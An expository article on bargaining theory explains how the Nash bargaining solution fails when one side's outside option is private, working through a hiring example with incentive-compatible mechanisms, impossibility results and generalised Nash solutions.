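# Bargaining when one side's outside option is private information

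## The Nash solution, outside options and private information

Bargaining theory studies how two parties who could both gain from a deal settle its terms. The parties might be a firm and a job applicant, a landlord and a tenant, or two governments in a trade dispute. Usually a range of terms would leave both better off than no deal. Each party's fallback, which is what it would get without a deal, sets one end of that range, and in the standard theory the two fallbacks also determine where in the range they settle. That theory assumes that both parties know both fallbacks. In practice, a job applicant knows what other offers they have, the firm has to guess, and the applicant has a reason to exaggerate.

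### Nash's solution

The standard theory comes from Nash (1950). *The Bargaining Problem* asks, without modelling the haggling itself, how much two people should expect from a chance to bargain if both are highly rational and equally skilled at it. Each has a utility function, a numerical scale of preference on which a coin toss between two outcomes lies halfway between them. Each possible agreement is a point whose coordinates are the two utilities, and these points form the feasible set. The set is convex (the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it) because the parties can always agree to draw lots between two deals. The disagreement point is the pair of payoffs that the two get if they do not cooperate, and each party's part of it is that party's disagreement payoff.

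Nash then laid down conditions for a reasonable solution, which textbooks count as four axioms. The solution must not depend on the units or the zero of either utility scale, since those are arbitrary. It must be efficient, so the two never settle on a deal when another would be better for both. If the situation looks the same from both sides, both must get the same payoff, which was Nash's way of expressing equal skill. The least obvious condition is independence of irrelevant alternatives. If two people would pick a certain deal from a large set, they should still pick it when some of the other deals become impossible.

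Only one rule, the Nash solution, meets all four conditions. Among the feasible points that are at least as good as disagreement for both parties, it selects the one that maximizes the product (u1 − d1)(u2 − d2), where u1 and u2 are the parties' utilities and d1 and d2 are their disagreement payoffs.

The proof starts by rescaling the utilities so that the disagreement point is (0, 0) and the feasible point with the largest product of utilities is (1, 1). No feasible point can then have u1 + u2 above 2. If one did, the line segment from it to (1, 1) would also be feasible, because the feasible set is convex, and points on that segment close to (1, 1) would have a product above 1. The feasible set therefore fits inside a symmetric square with one side along the line u1 + u2 = 2. In that square, efficiency and symmetry make (1, 1) the only possible solution. By independence, (1, 1) is still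 the solution when the points outside the original set are removed.

Nash illustrated his solution with a barter between Bill and Jack, who own nine small goods between them. The product of their gains is largest when Bill gives up a book, a whip, a ball and a bat for a pen, a toy and a knife, a gain of 12 on Bill's utility scale and 5 on Jack's. Because the scales are arbitrary, these numbers don't show who gained more. If the parties can pay each other and value money in proportion to its amount, the solution gives each the same money profit over disagreement.

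To apply the Nash solution, one needs to know the disagreement payoffs, d1 and d2. Nash explicitly idealised the problem by assuming that each bargainer has "full knowledge of the tastes and preferences of the other".

### A worker and a firm

For example, suppose a firm gains 100 from filling a job and nothing if the job stays unfilled. The worker's outside option, meaning the best alternative to a deal with the firm, is a job elsewhere that pays either 20 or 60. Only the worker knows which. The firm thinks 20 has probability 3/4 and 60 has probability 1/4. Both parties care only about money.

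Suppose for now that the firm knows the worker's outside option, w. If w is also the worker's disagreement payoff, the Nash solution is the wage x that maximises (x − w)(100 − x), which is x = (100 + w)/2. A worker with an outside option of 20 gets 60, and one with an outside option of 60 gets 80. In each case the two sides split evenly the surplus the job creates over the worker's outside option, which is 80 in the first case and 40 in the second.

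### When leaving is an empty threat

Those wages depend on using the outside option as the disagreement payoff. Whether this is legitimate depends on why the parties want to settle. Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling*, compared two reasons, impatience and the fear that talks will collapse. In both of their models the parties take turns making offers, and the outcome approaches a Nash solution as the pressure to settle becomes very small, provided the disagreement point is chosen correctly.

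The firm and the worker take turns proposing a wage, starting with the firm, until one accepts the other's offer. Each refusal delays the next offer by one period, and there is no limit on the number of rounds. Because the two sides are impatient, a payment one period later is worth only δ times as much, where δ is a little below 1. Theorists look for an equilibrium in which nobody relies on a threat they would not want to carry out.

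If we ignore the outside option for now, the party whose turn it is to propose keeps some amount x. The other party can refuse, wait a period and then keep x itself, which is worth δx today, so it accepts δx and nothing less. Hence x = 100 − δx, or x = 100/(1 + δ). When δ is 0.95, the proposer keeps 51.3 and the other party gets 48.7. As the periods get shorter, δ approaches 1, the advantage of going first disappears and the wage approaches 50.

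Suppose the worker can leave after refusing an offer, as in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining*, a survey by Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein (1989). A worker with an outside option of 20 would do better to refuse and keep bargaining, which is worth 48.7, than to leave. The firm knows this, so the outside option does not affect the wage, which stays at about 50. A worker with an outside option of 60 would leave rather than take 50, so the firm has to offer 60. It has no reason to offer more, because if the worker refused 60 and waited a period to propose, the firm would then accept a wage of 62, which is worth only 58.9 today. In general, the wage is the larger of 50 and the outside option w.

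Under the outside option principle, an option that a party can collect only by leaving affects the deal only if it is worth more than what the party would get anyway. In that case, it sets a minimum for that party's share. Watson's *On the Outside-Option Principle with One-Sided Options* traces the principle to *An outside option experiment* by Binmore, Shaked and Sutton (1989), who also found support for it in the laboratory.

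The wages are again 60 and 80 if the parties are motivated by fear of a breakdown in talks instead of impatience. Suppose delay costs nothing, but after every refusal there is a small probability p that the talks end for good and the worker has to take the outside option. With p at 0.1 and w at 20, the firm offers 57.9 and the worker, on their turn, asks for 62.1. As p shrinks, both numbers approach 60. Every refusal risks forcing the worker to take the outside option, whether or not the worker would ever choose to leave, so the outside option belongs in the formula as the disagreement payoff.

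| Worker's outside option | Wage if the outside option is the disagreement payoff | Wage if the worker collects it only by choosing to leave |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60 | 50 |
| 60 | 80 | 60 |
| Average, at 3/4 and 1/4 | 65 | 52.5 |

The columns also differ in how the wage responds to the worker's alternative. If the alternative improves from 20 to 40, the wage in the middle column rises from 60 to 70, while the wage in the right-hand column does not change. Once the alternative exceeds 50, the right-hand wage rises one for one with it. For most workers, then, whether a better outside job raises pay depends on which column is used. According to Binmore and colleagues, models of wage negotiation commonly ignore timing and set the disagreement point at the payoffs from leaving. For a strike, they recommend using the parties' incomes during the strike instead.

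Legal scholars have made the same substitution, and Wickelgren (2004), in *On the Misuse of the Nash Bargaining Solution in Law and Economics*, shows the errors that can result. His simplest case is a house sale. The seller can go on living in the house during the talks, and that comfort is part of the disagreement payoff. A rival buyer's bid is an outside option, because the seller gets the money only by ending the talks. In a second, stylised court case, a miner has promised to restore a farmer's topsoil, which would cost the miner 30,000 dollars and is worth 8,000 to the farmer. If the farmer can insist on performance, splitting the 22,000 of savings evenly means the miner pays 19,000 to be let off. But the farmer cannot have the soil back and still bargain over it, so insisting on performance is an outside option, and an offer of 8,000 already matches it. The miner also loses nothing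 by waiting, so nothing pushes the payment above 8,000. In the hiring example, delay hurts the firm too, which is why the worker can expect 50 even with a poor alternative.

The principle depends on details of the procedure. The worker above can leave only after refusing an offer, so the firm always has a last chance to keep the worker. If a party can instead walk away as soon as the other side refuses its offer, as on the telephone, several equilibria exist, and the other side believes the threat "this is my final offer" in only some of them. Watson found a different exception, for cases where one party's leaving gives the two together nearly as much as a deal would. In his example, a manufacturer can launch a product worth 10 under an old contract that gives the inventor 9. The principle implies that the manufacturer can hold out for a new, even split. Yet there is also an equilibrium in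 which both expect the manufacturer to launch at the first refusal, and then the manufacturer gets only 1. This exception does not apply to the hiring example, because the firm gets nothing when the worker leaves.

### Types, mechanisms and honest reports

So far the firm has known w. Wickelgren notes in passing that a miner who did not know what the soil was worth to the farmer might offer more than that value to reduce the risk of a refusal. Theorists model this kind of situation by treating the unknown value as a random draw that only one party has seen. Each possible value is a type. In the hiring example, the low type has an outside option of 20 and the high type has one of 60. The firm gives them probabilities of 3/4 and 1/4 before the talks begin, and these are its prior. Only the worker knows the true type, so this is one-sided private information, in which the worker is the informed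 side and the firm is the uninformed side.

A mechanism is any rule that turns what the parties say into an agreement, a breakdown or a chance of each. The idea goes back to the economist Leonid Hurwicz. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007), he treated institutions as systems for exchanging messages. Under one such rule, the worker reports an outside option. If the report is 20, the firm hires the worker at a wage of 60. If it is 60, the firm hires the worker at 80 with probability 2/3, and otherwise the talks break down and the worker takes the outside option. Since a breakdown under a rule like this sends the worker straight to the other job, the outside option is also the disagreement payoff.

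A mechanism is incentive compatible if no type gains by pretending to be another. Under the rule just described, a low type that tells the truth gets 60. If it claims an outside option of 60, it gets 80 with probability 2/3 and 20 otherwise, which also averages 60, so it gains nothing by lying. A high type expects 73.3 from telling the truth and only 60 from claiming to be low. A mechanism is individually rational if every type expects at least its disagreement payoff. This one is, because the low type expects 60, above its disagreement payoff of 20, and the high type expects 73.3, above its disagreement payoff of 60.

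Efficiency is harder to define, because it depends on what one compares the outcome with. Holmstrom and Myerson (1983), in *Efficient and Durable Decision Rules with Incomplete Information*, distinguished six versions, according to when one measures the parties' welfare and whether one takes the need for honest reports into account. One of the two that matter most here is ex post efficiency, which requires that the outcome leave no gain unused, whatever the types turn out to be. The job is worth more to the firm than either outside option is to the worker, so ex post efficiency means hiring both types for certain. The rule above is not ex post efficient, because one high type in three goes elsewhere, and 40 is lost each time.

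A mechanism is incentive efficient if no other incentive-compatible mechanism is at least as good for every type and better for some, with the firm counting as a single type. The same rule meets this standard. Raising the high type's chance of a job by one percentage point creates 0.4 of value in a quarter of cases, or 0.1 on average. It also makes a false report 0.4 more attractive to the low type, even if the high type's wage falls just enough to leave the high type no better off. To keep reports honest, the firm must pay the low type 0.4 more in three quarters of cases, or 0.3 on average, which is more than the 0.1 of value created, so the firm loses. Lowering the chance destroys value without letting the firm pay anyone less, unless some type of worker ends up worse off. Myerson (2007), in *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, presents it as one of the field's main contributions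 to judge a rule against other rules that people would follow honestly, instead of judging a single outcome.

Real negotiations usually involve opening bids, silences, bluffs and deadlines rather than direct reports of outside options, and nobody could check every possible procedure one by one. The revelation principle makes such a check unnecessary. For any equilibrium of any mechanism, there is an incentive-compatible mechanism in which each party simply reports its type and the outcomes are exactly the same.

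Suppose the firm first offers 60. If the worker refuses, the vacancy disappears with probability 1/3; otherwise the firm offers 80. Neither side mentions outside options. The low type accepts 60, because holding out is worth no more than that, and the high type holds out. Each type's outcome is the same as under the reporting rule.

The general proof works the same way. Each type has some best way of behaving in the original procedure. Under a new rule, each party reports a type, and the rule carries out whatever that type would have done. A low type who reported "high" would get what it could have got by acting like a high type in the original procedure, an option it had already turned down. As Myerson puts it, "nobody can gain by lying to himself". The philosopher Allan Gibbard published the first version in 1973, several economists independently extended it later in the decade, and Myerson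 gave it its most general form.

The principle guarantees that an honest equilibrium exists, but not that it is the only one. Under the hiring rule, low types do equally well by being honest or claiming 60, so they could all rationally claim 60. Workers would do no worse, but the firm's expected profit would fall from 33.3 to 13.3. Paying the low type a cent more than 60 breaks the tie. Bad equilibria are harder to remove in other mechanisms, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes a separate branch of theory, which the economist Eric Maskin began, that looks for rules with no bad equilibria.

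For the hiring example, the principle reduces every negotiation to four numbers: a probability of hiring (q20 or q60) and a wage (x20 or x60) for each report. The low type reports honestly if q20(x20 − 20) ≥ q60(x60 − 20), and the high type reports honestly if q60(x60 − 60) ≥ q20(x20 − 60). Both types take part willingly if q20(x20 − 20) and q60(x60 − 60) are at least zero. To check whether any procedure could give the low type a wage of 60 and the high type a wage of 80, with both certain to be hired, we only need to put those numbers into the inequalities.

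## Why the Nash solution fails when the outside option is private

If the firm hires both types for certain, at a wage of 60 or 80 depending on the outside option they report, a low type gains 40 over its outside option by reporting honestly and 60 by claiming an outside option of 60. Every low type therefore claims the better outside option, and the firm pays everyone 80. It earns 20 on each hire, instead of the 35 it would average if it could observe workers' outside options.

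The firm can't detect the lie, because a low type who claims 60 looks like a high type. It can only deter the lie by attaching a penalty to the claim that hurts the low type more than the high type. A lower wage would hurt both equally, but when the wage on offer is 80, a breakdown costs the low type 60 and the high type only 20. So the firm has to turn away some of the workers who claim 60. If it hires them at 80 with probability q, a low type expects to gain 60q by lying and 40 by being honest, so q can be at most 2/3. This is why the firm turned away one high type in three under the earlier reporting rule. Averaged over both types, the lost gains are 3.3 out of a possible 70.

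Bargaining needs to break down less often when the two wages are closer. If the low type's wage stays at 60, the firm can hire the high type at 70 with probability 4/5, or at 60 for certain. The firm can also give each type the same average payoff as under the Nash solution, 60 and 80, but only by offering 100 to workers who claim an outside option of 60 and hiring half of them. It then earns nothing on those workers, and its average profit drops from 35 to 30.

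### Averaging the outside options

An obvious repair is for the firm to ignore what the worker says and use the average outside option, which it knows to be 30, in the formula. The wage is then 65, which both types accept, so no gains from trade are lost. Neither type can gain by lying, since the wage doesn't depend on any report. Compared with the full-information wages, the low type gets 5 more and the high type 15 less.

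This works only because the better outside job pays 60. With these probabilities, both types accept the averaged formula's wage only if the higher option is below about 65.7. If the better job pays 80, the average rises to 35 and the formula gives 67.5, which a worker with that option refuses. The talks then fail in a quarter of cases, although the worker is worth 20 more to this firm than the other job pays. Any single wage between 80 and 100 would have suited both types and the firm. The 67.5 wage is also wrong for the workers who accept it, since they all have an option of 20, for which the Nash solution is 60.

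Nash's framework does justify averaging in one situation, when both parties share the uncertainty. On his utility scales, a lottery is worth the average of its outcomes, so if neither party could learn which outside job the worker would get until after the talks had failed, the worker's disagreement payoff would be 30. Bossert and Peters (1999), in *Efficient Solutions to Bargaining Problems with Uncertain Disagreement Points*, describe earlier work on shared uncertainty, including solutions under which parties would rather settle at once, on the basis of expected payoffs, than wait until the uncertainty clears up. Chun (2021), in *Axioms concerning uncertain disagreement points in 2-person bargaining problems*, characterises a family of solutions for such cases that includes the Nash solution.

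Even when neither side knows the disagreement point, using its average is not always justified. *Nash's bargaining solution when the disagreement point is random* (2005) covers parties who learn the true disagreement point if they fail to agree, and then get a second chance to agree. Averaging is the only solution that meets all the paper's axioms, but one axiom assumes that some fixed point can replace the uncertain one. Without that axiom, several solutions are possible.

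In the hiring example, the worker knows whether their disagreement payoff is 20 or 60, so using the average of 30 wrongly treats the firm's ignorance as shared. Averaging also conflicts with Nash's axiom that the units of utility are arbitrary. Once the worker knows their type, the low type and the high type are in effect two different people, each with their own utility scale. Suppose we measure the high type's utility in units half as large, which doubles every number on that scale. The worker's average gain from a wage x becomes 3/4(x − 20) + 1/4 · 2(x − 60), which equals 1.25(x − 36). The product of this and the firm's gain, 100 − x, is largest at a wage of 68 instead of 65, although the axiom requires that a change of units leave the wage the same.

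Using money as the common unit is reasonable if both types care only about money, but it is an extra assumption that Nash's axioms do not include. Myerson (1984), in *Two-Person Bargaining Problems with Incomplete Information*, generalised the Nash solution using a separate axiom on this point, probability invariance.

### Why an efficient deal cannot reward a private outside option

Any flat wage from 60 to 100 avoids waste, but it pays the high type no more than the low type. Van Damme and Lang (2024), in *Two-Person Bargaining when the Disagreement Point is Private Information*, proved that no procedure can hire both types for certain and still pay the high type more, and their result covers a broad class of problems. In their model, only the disagreement payoffs are private. Both parties know what every possible agreement is worth to each of them, and that some agreement beats disagreement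 whatever the types are.

When only one side has private information, an ex post efficient and incentive-compatible mechanism must give both types of worker the same average wage, which makes it type-independent. An ex post efficient mechanism never ends in a breakdown, so no worker collects the outside option, and each report leads to a wage or a lottery over wages. Both types rank those lotteries in the same way, because an outside option matters to a worker only if the worker might end up with it. If one report led to a higher average wage than the other, both types would make that report. In the hiring example, setting both hiring probabilities to 1 reduces the inequalities to x20 ≥ x60 and x60 ≥ x20, so x20 = x60.

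Only the average payment has to be the same for both reports, so the firm could pay 70 on one and toss a coin between 60 and 80 on the other. The proof also doesn't use the Nash solution. A firm that could dictate terms would like to pay each type exactly its outside option, 20 or 60, but it faces the same obstacle.

Van Damme and Lang give an example in which the private information is each person's attitude to risk. Two people must decide who gets an indivisible dollar, and they can agree to a lottery. If they fail to agree, each gets 25 cents. Risk aversion acts like a better outside option, because it makes a certain 25 cents more attractive relative to a gamble on the dollar. If a dollar has utility 1 and nothing has utility 0, and one person values the 25 cents at 0.25 while the more cautious person values it at 0.4, the Nash solution gives the more cautious person the dollar with probability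 57.5%. But if their attitudes are private, and both know that each prefers a fair coin toss to disagreement, any mechanism that treats them alike and never wastes the dollar must give each an even chance, however cautious either one is.

In the hiring example, the result nearly holds even if the parties tolerate an occasional breakdown. A rule that wastes little surplus can adjust the wage only slightly to the worker's outside option. With the low type's wage at 60, a 1% chance of breakdown after a worker claims an outside option of 60 lets the firm raise the high type's wage to 60.4. A 10% chance lets the firm raise it to 64.4.

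### When both sides have private alternatives

So far the firm's fallback has been zero, and the worker has known it. Suppose the firm also has a private alternative, such as a second applicant. If the two alternatives are independent, the short proof still works for each side separately. But they may well be related, since workers have good offers and firms have few applicants when jobs are plentiful. The firm's alternative is then evidence about the worker's claim, and a mechanism can check one report against the other. Van Damme and Lang thought it natural that such a check would allow efficient deals that favour the side with the better alternative. In the extreme case, each side can work out the other's alternative exactly, so neither alternative is private and the Nash solution applies.

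Their main theorem rules this out under two conditions. Every combination of types must have positive probability, and the Pareto frontier, the set of deals that neither party can improve on without hurting the other, must be a straight line. The frontier is straight in the hiring example because each extra dollar in wages moves one dollar from the employer to the worker.

The proof treats any ex post efficient mechanism for splitting 100 as a game in which each player chooses which type to report. Whatever they report, the two payoffs add up to 100, so one player's gain is the other's loss. The true types don't affect these payoffs, because nobody ever collects an outside option. The types are drawn at random, and each player's type acts as a recommendation to report that type. Incentive compatibility means that nobody gains by ignoring the recommendation, so the distribution of truthful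 reports is a correlated equilibrium of the game.

In a two-player game where the payoffs always total 100, each player has a strategy that guarantees a certain average payoff whatever the opponent does, and the two guaranteed amounts also add up to 100. Suppose they are 55 and 45. Every type of the first player must expect at least 55, since it could ignore the recommendation and play the safe strategy. If some type expected more, the first player's average over all types would exceed 55, and the second player's would fall below the 45 it can guarantee. So every type of the first player expects exactly 55, and every type of the second expects exactly 45.

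An efficient mechanism can reward the better alternative when the two sides' alternatives are correlated. Suppose two sides are dividing 100. One has an alternative worth 45 and the other has one worth 20, and only they know which is which. A rule gives the Nash shares, 62.5 to the side that reports 45 and 37.5 to the side that reports 20, and ends the talks if the reports match. If one side lies while the other is honest, the reports match and the liar gets only its alternative, which is 45 instead of 62.5 or 20 instead of 37.5. Both sides therefore report honestly, and the talks never fail.

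If matching alternatives have any chance of occurring, the rule is no longer ex post efficient, and by the theorem no efficient rule can achieve the same result. But if they occur once in a thousand cases, the same rule wastes gains only in those cases and still gives the stronger side 62.5. Unlike in the hiring example, a small amount of waste allows a large response. Van Damme and Lang discuss a weaker standard of efficiency, which allows a small chance of breakdown whatever the types, and accept that type-dependent mechanisms can meet it. They find the standard unattractive because parties who would reopen a bad outcome would do so however rare it was. That may be so, but where the two alternatives are strongly opposed, the theorem is a weak guide to what almost efficient bargaining can achieve.

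The frontier is curved when some compromise is better for both sides than a lottery between their favourite deals. Van Damme and Lang showed that the result still holds in this case if at least one side has no more than two types, but can fail with three types on each side. In their counterexample, each side's favourite deal is worth 1 to that side and 0 to the other, and a compromise is worth 0.7 to both. Strong types nearly always face weak types. A strong type gets a mixture of the compromise and its favourite deal, worth 0.75, which leaves the weak type about 0.58. If both sides claim to be strong, they play a guessing game whose winner gets their favourite deal. The outcome counts as efficient because no change can help the loser without hurting the winner, but the game is worth only 0.5 to each side on average. A weak type who pretends to be strong will probably end up in that game,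 and so prefers to be honest. Unlike a straight frontier, a curved one contains poor gambles of this kind, which can deter lying without a breakdown.

Payments make the frontier a straight line if the parties have enough money. In the version that van Damme and Lang published in *Games and Economic Behavior* in 2025, the result for payments holds under a condition on the parties' budgets. The 2024 version shows that a party may need a very large budget when it assigns a small probability to some of the other side's types.

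The theorem also holds only for two players, because the proof depends on one player's loss being the other's gain. Van Damme and Lang construct a case with three players and one prize, in which each player's fallback is worth either nothing or a fixed amount under a third of the prize. All three report their fallbacks. If the reports agree, each player has a one-in-three chance of winning; otherwise, the two whose reports match toss a coin for the prize. The prize is therefore always awarded. For suitable probabilities under which the fallbacks tend to be alike, a player with the better fallback wins 36.7% of the time, a player with the worse one wins 30% of the time, and all three prefer to report honestly.

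### When a deal may not be worth making

The best-known impossibility theorem in this area concerns a different problem. In *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) consider a seller and a buyer who each privately know what an object is worth to them. The two values are independent and their possible ranges overlap, so the seller sometimes values the object more than the buyer does, in which case the efficient outcome is no trade. Myerson and Satterthwaite prove that no incentive-compatible and individually rational mechanism can be ex post efficient here without money from an outsider.

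Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000), in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information*, use a particular rule to explain why efficient trade can require outside money when values are private. Under this rule, trade takes place whenever the buyer reports a higher value than the seller. The buyer pays the seller's reported value, and the seller receives the buyer's. Neither gains by misreporting, because each receives the whole gain from trade, but an outsider has to fund the difference between what the buyer pays and what the seller receives. Any other efficient mechanism with honest reports gives each type the same expected payoff, apart from a fixed fee. The fee can't exceed what the least eager type expects to gain, or that type will stay away. If the two values are independent and equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, a seller with value 1 and a buyer with value 0 expect no gain.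 No fee can then be charged, and the outsider has to pay the average gain from trade, 1/6.

If the seller's value lies between 0 and 0.4 and the buyer's between 0.6 and 1, the problem disappears. The least eager seller and the least eager buyer each expect to gain 0.4, so fees of up to 0.8 in total easily cover the average gain of 0.6. A fixed price of 0.5 also works and is simpler, like the flat wage in the hiring example. When everyone knows that a deal is worth making, efficiency is easy to achieve, though the parties give up a price that responds to their private information. In Myerson and Satterthwaite's problem, the object should change hands in some cases and not in others, so an efficient outcome has to respond to private information, and efficiency becomes impossible.

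The best available mechanism in the 0-to-1 case allows trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4, and it achieves 84% of the possible gains. A simple game can do equally well. Both sides name a price at the same time and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint of the two prices. In equilibrium, a seller with value 0.6 asks for 0.65 and a buyer with value 0.6 offers about 0.48. Some worthwhile trades fail because each side exaggerates a little in this way.

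This impossibility requires private information on both sides. Suppose the worker's outside option is either 20 or 120, and the job is worth 100 to the firm. If the firm offers 100, a worker with an option of 20 accepts and one with 120 declines, which is efficient, though it leaves the firm with no profit. Efficient trade is sometimes possible even when both sides have private information and their ranges of values overlap. If the seller's value is 1 or 4 and the buyer's is 0 or 3, each with equal probability, a price of 2 produces trade exactly when it should happen. Myerson and Satterthwaite point out that this stops working if values in between have even a small probability. Garratt and Pycia (2014), in *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, drop the assumption that an extra dollar is worth the same to people however much money they have. They find that efficient trade is then possible if preferences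 don't depend too strongly on the private information.

Van Damme and Lang adapted their model from Börgers and Postl's *Efficient Compromising* (2009), which has a similar impossibility result. In that paper, two partners rank three restaurants in opposite orders and can't pay each other. Each privately knows how much they would like the restaurant they both rank second. Whether going there is efficient depends on both partners' feelings, and no rule can always make the efficient choice and also get them to report those feelings honestly. Van Damme and Lang replaced that option with disagreement, which is never worth choosing, and this made efficiency possible again.

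*Veto Constraint in Mechanism Design* (Compte and Jehiel, 2009) considers parties dividing an amount that both know. Each has a private outside option and can veto any outcome worth less to them than that option. Compte and Jehiel found that some waste is inevitable however the outside options are correlated, so long as the private information is sufficiently spread out. This finding can't apply where a single split beats every possible pair of outside options, since the parties could agree on that split.

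### Equal gains for every type

The parties might drop Nash's formula and share the gains equally. With full information and monetary transfers, this gives the same wages as Nash's formula, 60 and 80. The flat wage of 65 also shares the gains equally on average, with the worker and the firm each gaining 35, but a low type gains 45 and a high type only 5. Suppose the parties instead require that each type of worker expect the same gain as the firm.

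A low type can always imitate a high type. It then gets the high type's gain, plus an extra 40 whenever the firm hires it, because it gives up an outside option of 20 instead of 60. Both types must gain the same amount when honest, so the low type does better by lying unless the firm never hires anyone who claims 60. The high type therefore gains nothing, and under equal division the low type and the firm must gain nothing too. But hiring a low type creates a gain of 80 that someone has to receive, so the firm can't hire the low type either. Equal division thus leads to certain disagreement, even though everyone knows that a deal is better.

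Van Damme and Lang proved that this happens in general when types are independent and the parties cannot pay each other after a breakdown. If they can, only the pair of weakest types can reach a deal. In the hiring example, the firm would hire the low type at 50 and pay the high type 30 to leave. Each type of worker then gains 30, as does the firm on average, but the high type still takes the other job.

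### What a better alternative is worth

A central piece of advice in *Getting to Yes*, the negotiation handbook by Roger Fisher and William Ury, is to improve your BATNA, the best alternative to a negotiated agreement: "The better your BATNA, the greater your power". This holds under the Nash solution when the outside option is the disagreement payoff and the other side can see it. When the alternative is private and the mechanism is efficient, a better BATNA adds nothing to the wage. The outside option principle also weakens the advice, but there the reason is that the firm knows a worker with a poor alternative won't leave. When the alternative is private, a worker with a good alternative might well leave, and the firm can't tell that worker from one who is bluffing.

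Van Damme and Lang call the advice to acquire better alternatives incomplete, though their model can't test it directly because it takes the possible alternatives as given. A better alternative still helps the worker if the talks fail, or if the worker can prove it, for instance with a written offer, because then it is no longer private. It can also help if the firm only learns that good offers have become more common. If the probability of an option of 60 rises from 1/4 to 1/2, the averaged formula gives both types a wage of 70 instead of 65. An improvement that the firm neither sees nor suspects does not change the wage.

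A private outside option can affect the talks themselves only if the parties accept some breakdowns. The main generalisations of the Nash solution, Harsanyi and Selten's *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information* (1972) and Myerson's of 1984, allow for them. Van Damme and Lang doubt that rational parties would stick to such a solution. Suppose a rule hires workers who claim an outside option of 60 with probability 2/3. If low types are honest, the firm learns from a breakdown that it has lost a high type. Both sides would prefer any wage between 60 and 100 to parting, so they will reopen the talks if they can. Low types expect this and claim 60 too, so the rule no longer works.

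The force of this argument depends on whether a breakdown is final. If the firm has since hired someone else, the parties can't reopen negotiations. If they can always resume bargaining, the argument is hard to reject, and Van Damme and Lang conclude that theorists don't yet have a good solution for that case. Requiring efficiency isn't always enough to determine one. It is enough when the two sides are in identical positions and the frontier is straight, because each side must then expect half. In the hiring example, it implies only that both types get the same average wage, somewhere between 60 and 100.

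## Extensions of the Nash solution to private information

A rule that pays the high type more than the low type has to turn some workers away. Theorists extending the Nash solution to private information therefore have to decide how much waste to accept and how to divide the remaining gains among the firm, the low type and the high type. Myerson (1985), in *Analysis of two bargaining problems with incomplete information*, recommends finding the rules that are feasible when people may lie, narrowing these to the efficient ones, and then looking for an equitable one that skilled negotiators with equal bargaining ability would be likely to adopt.

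### The efficient rules

Let F be the firm's average gain, and let L and H be the average gains of the low type and the high type over their outside options. Suppose the firm always hires workers who report 20 and hires those who report 60 with probability q. Hiring a low type creates 80 and hiring a high type creates 40, so the average gain is 60 + 10q. The parties share this total:

F + 3/4 L + 1/4 H = 60 + 10q

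A low type who claims 60 gets the high type's gain, plus another 40 whenever the firm hires it. Honesty therefore requires L ≥ H + 40q, which means that 10q can be at most (L − H)/4. Substituting this into the first line gives a limit on every incentive-compatible rule:

F + L/2 + H/2 ≤ 60

If the firm turned away some workers who report 20, the limit would be lower still. A rule that reaches 60 is incentive efficient, because no other rule can raise one of the three gains without lowering another. Many rules reach 60, including the flat wage of 65 and the rule that pays 60 or 80 and hires two thirds of those who report 60. The flat wage gives the firm 35, the low type 45 and the high type 5, and 35 + 22.5 + 2.5 = 60.

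The two types have equal weights in this formula, although the low type is three times as common. An extra dollar for the high type costs the firm only 25 cents in average wages, but it also makes lying more attractive to the low type, so the firm has to turn away more workers who claim 60, which costs another 25 cents. An extra dollar for the low type costs 75 cents in wages, but it makes lying less attractive, so the firm can hire more high types and recover 25 cents.

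### A product with a factor for each type

When both sides know the outside option, the Nash solution maximises the product of two gains. In *A Generalized Nash Solution for Two-Person Bargaining Games with Incomplete Information*, Harsanyi and Selten gave each type its own factor in the product, with the type's prior probability as the exponent. For the hiring example, the generalised product is

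L^(3/4) × H^(1/4) × F

If the firm were certain of the worker's type, this would be the ordinary Nash product. Because of the exponents, splitting a type into identical subtypes makes no difference. If we divide the low types into two equal groups by whether their birthday falls on an odd or an even date, each group has probability 3/8, and L^(3/8) × L^(3/8) is still L^(3/4). Harsanyi and Selten made this one of their axioms. The product also avoids the averaged formula's problem with units. Doubling the high type's utility scale multiplies the product by the same number for every rule, so the best rule stays the same.

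Harsanyi and Selten set up a particular bargaining game, identified a class of equilibria with special stability properties, and maximised the product over only the payoffs from those equilibria and from random mixtures of them. De Clippel, Fanning and Rozen (2019) explain in *Bargaining over Contingent Contracts Under Incomplete Information* that Myerson then pointed out that one could maximise the same product over all payoffs that incentive-compatible mechanisms can achieve. He did so in *Incentive Compatability and the Bargaining Problem* (1977), which a journal published in 1979.

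In the hiring example, we maximise the product subject to F + L/2 + H/2 = 60 by dividing the 60 among the three terms in proportion to their exponents. The exponents are 1, 3/4 and 1/4, which add up to 2, so F is 30, L/2 is 22.5 and H/2 is 7.5. The low type gains 45 and the high type gains 15. Workers are honest only if 40q is at most the difference between these gains, 30, so the firm hires workers who claim 60 with probability 3/4.

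The low type therefore gets a wage of 65. The high type gets a wage of 80, because a gain of 20 with probability 3/4 averages 15. A low type who lied would gain 60 with probability 3/4, which averages 45, the same as it gains by being honest. The firm earns 35 on each low type and 20 on each high type it hires, which averages 26.25 + 3.75 = 30. Talks fail in one case out of 16, for an average loss of 2.5 out of a possible 70.

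The best flat wage, about 72, would avoid breakdowns and give a generalised product only 1.6% below the maximum. If the low type had a probability of 2/3 or less, instead of 3/4, a flat wage would maximise the generalised product and the firm would hire everyone.

### Taking turns as dictator

Myerson's 1984 neutral solution instead starts from a procedure in which a fair coin toss chooses one party to dictate the terms. The other party can only accept them or take the disagreement outcome.

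When the firm knows the worker's outside option, this procedure leads to the Nash solution. A worker with an outside option of 20 would demand 100, and the firm would offer 20, so the average wage is 60. With an outside option of 60, the two wages are 100 and 60, which average 80.

When only the worker knows the outside option, a worker who dictates still demands 100. The firm offers 20, which only the low type accepts, because this earns it 60 on average and an offer of 60 to everyone would earn only 40. Averaging the two outcomes gives the following gains:

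| | Worker dictates | Firm dictates | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low type's gain | 80 | 0 | 40 |
| High type's gain | 40 | 0 | 20 |
| Firm's gain | 0 | 60 | 30 |

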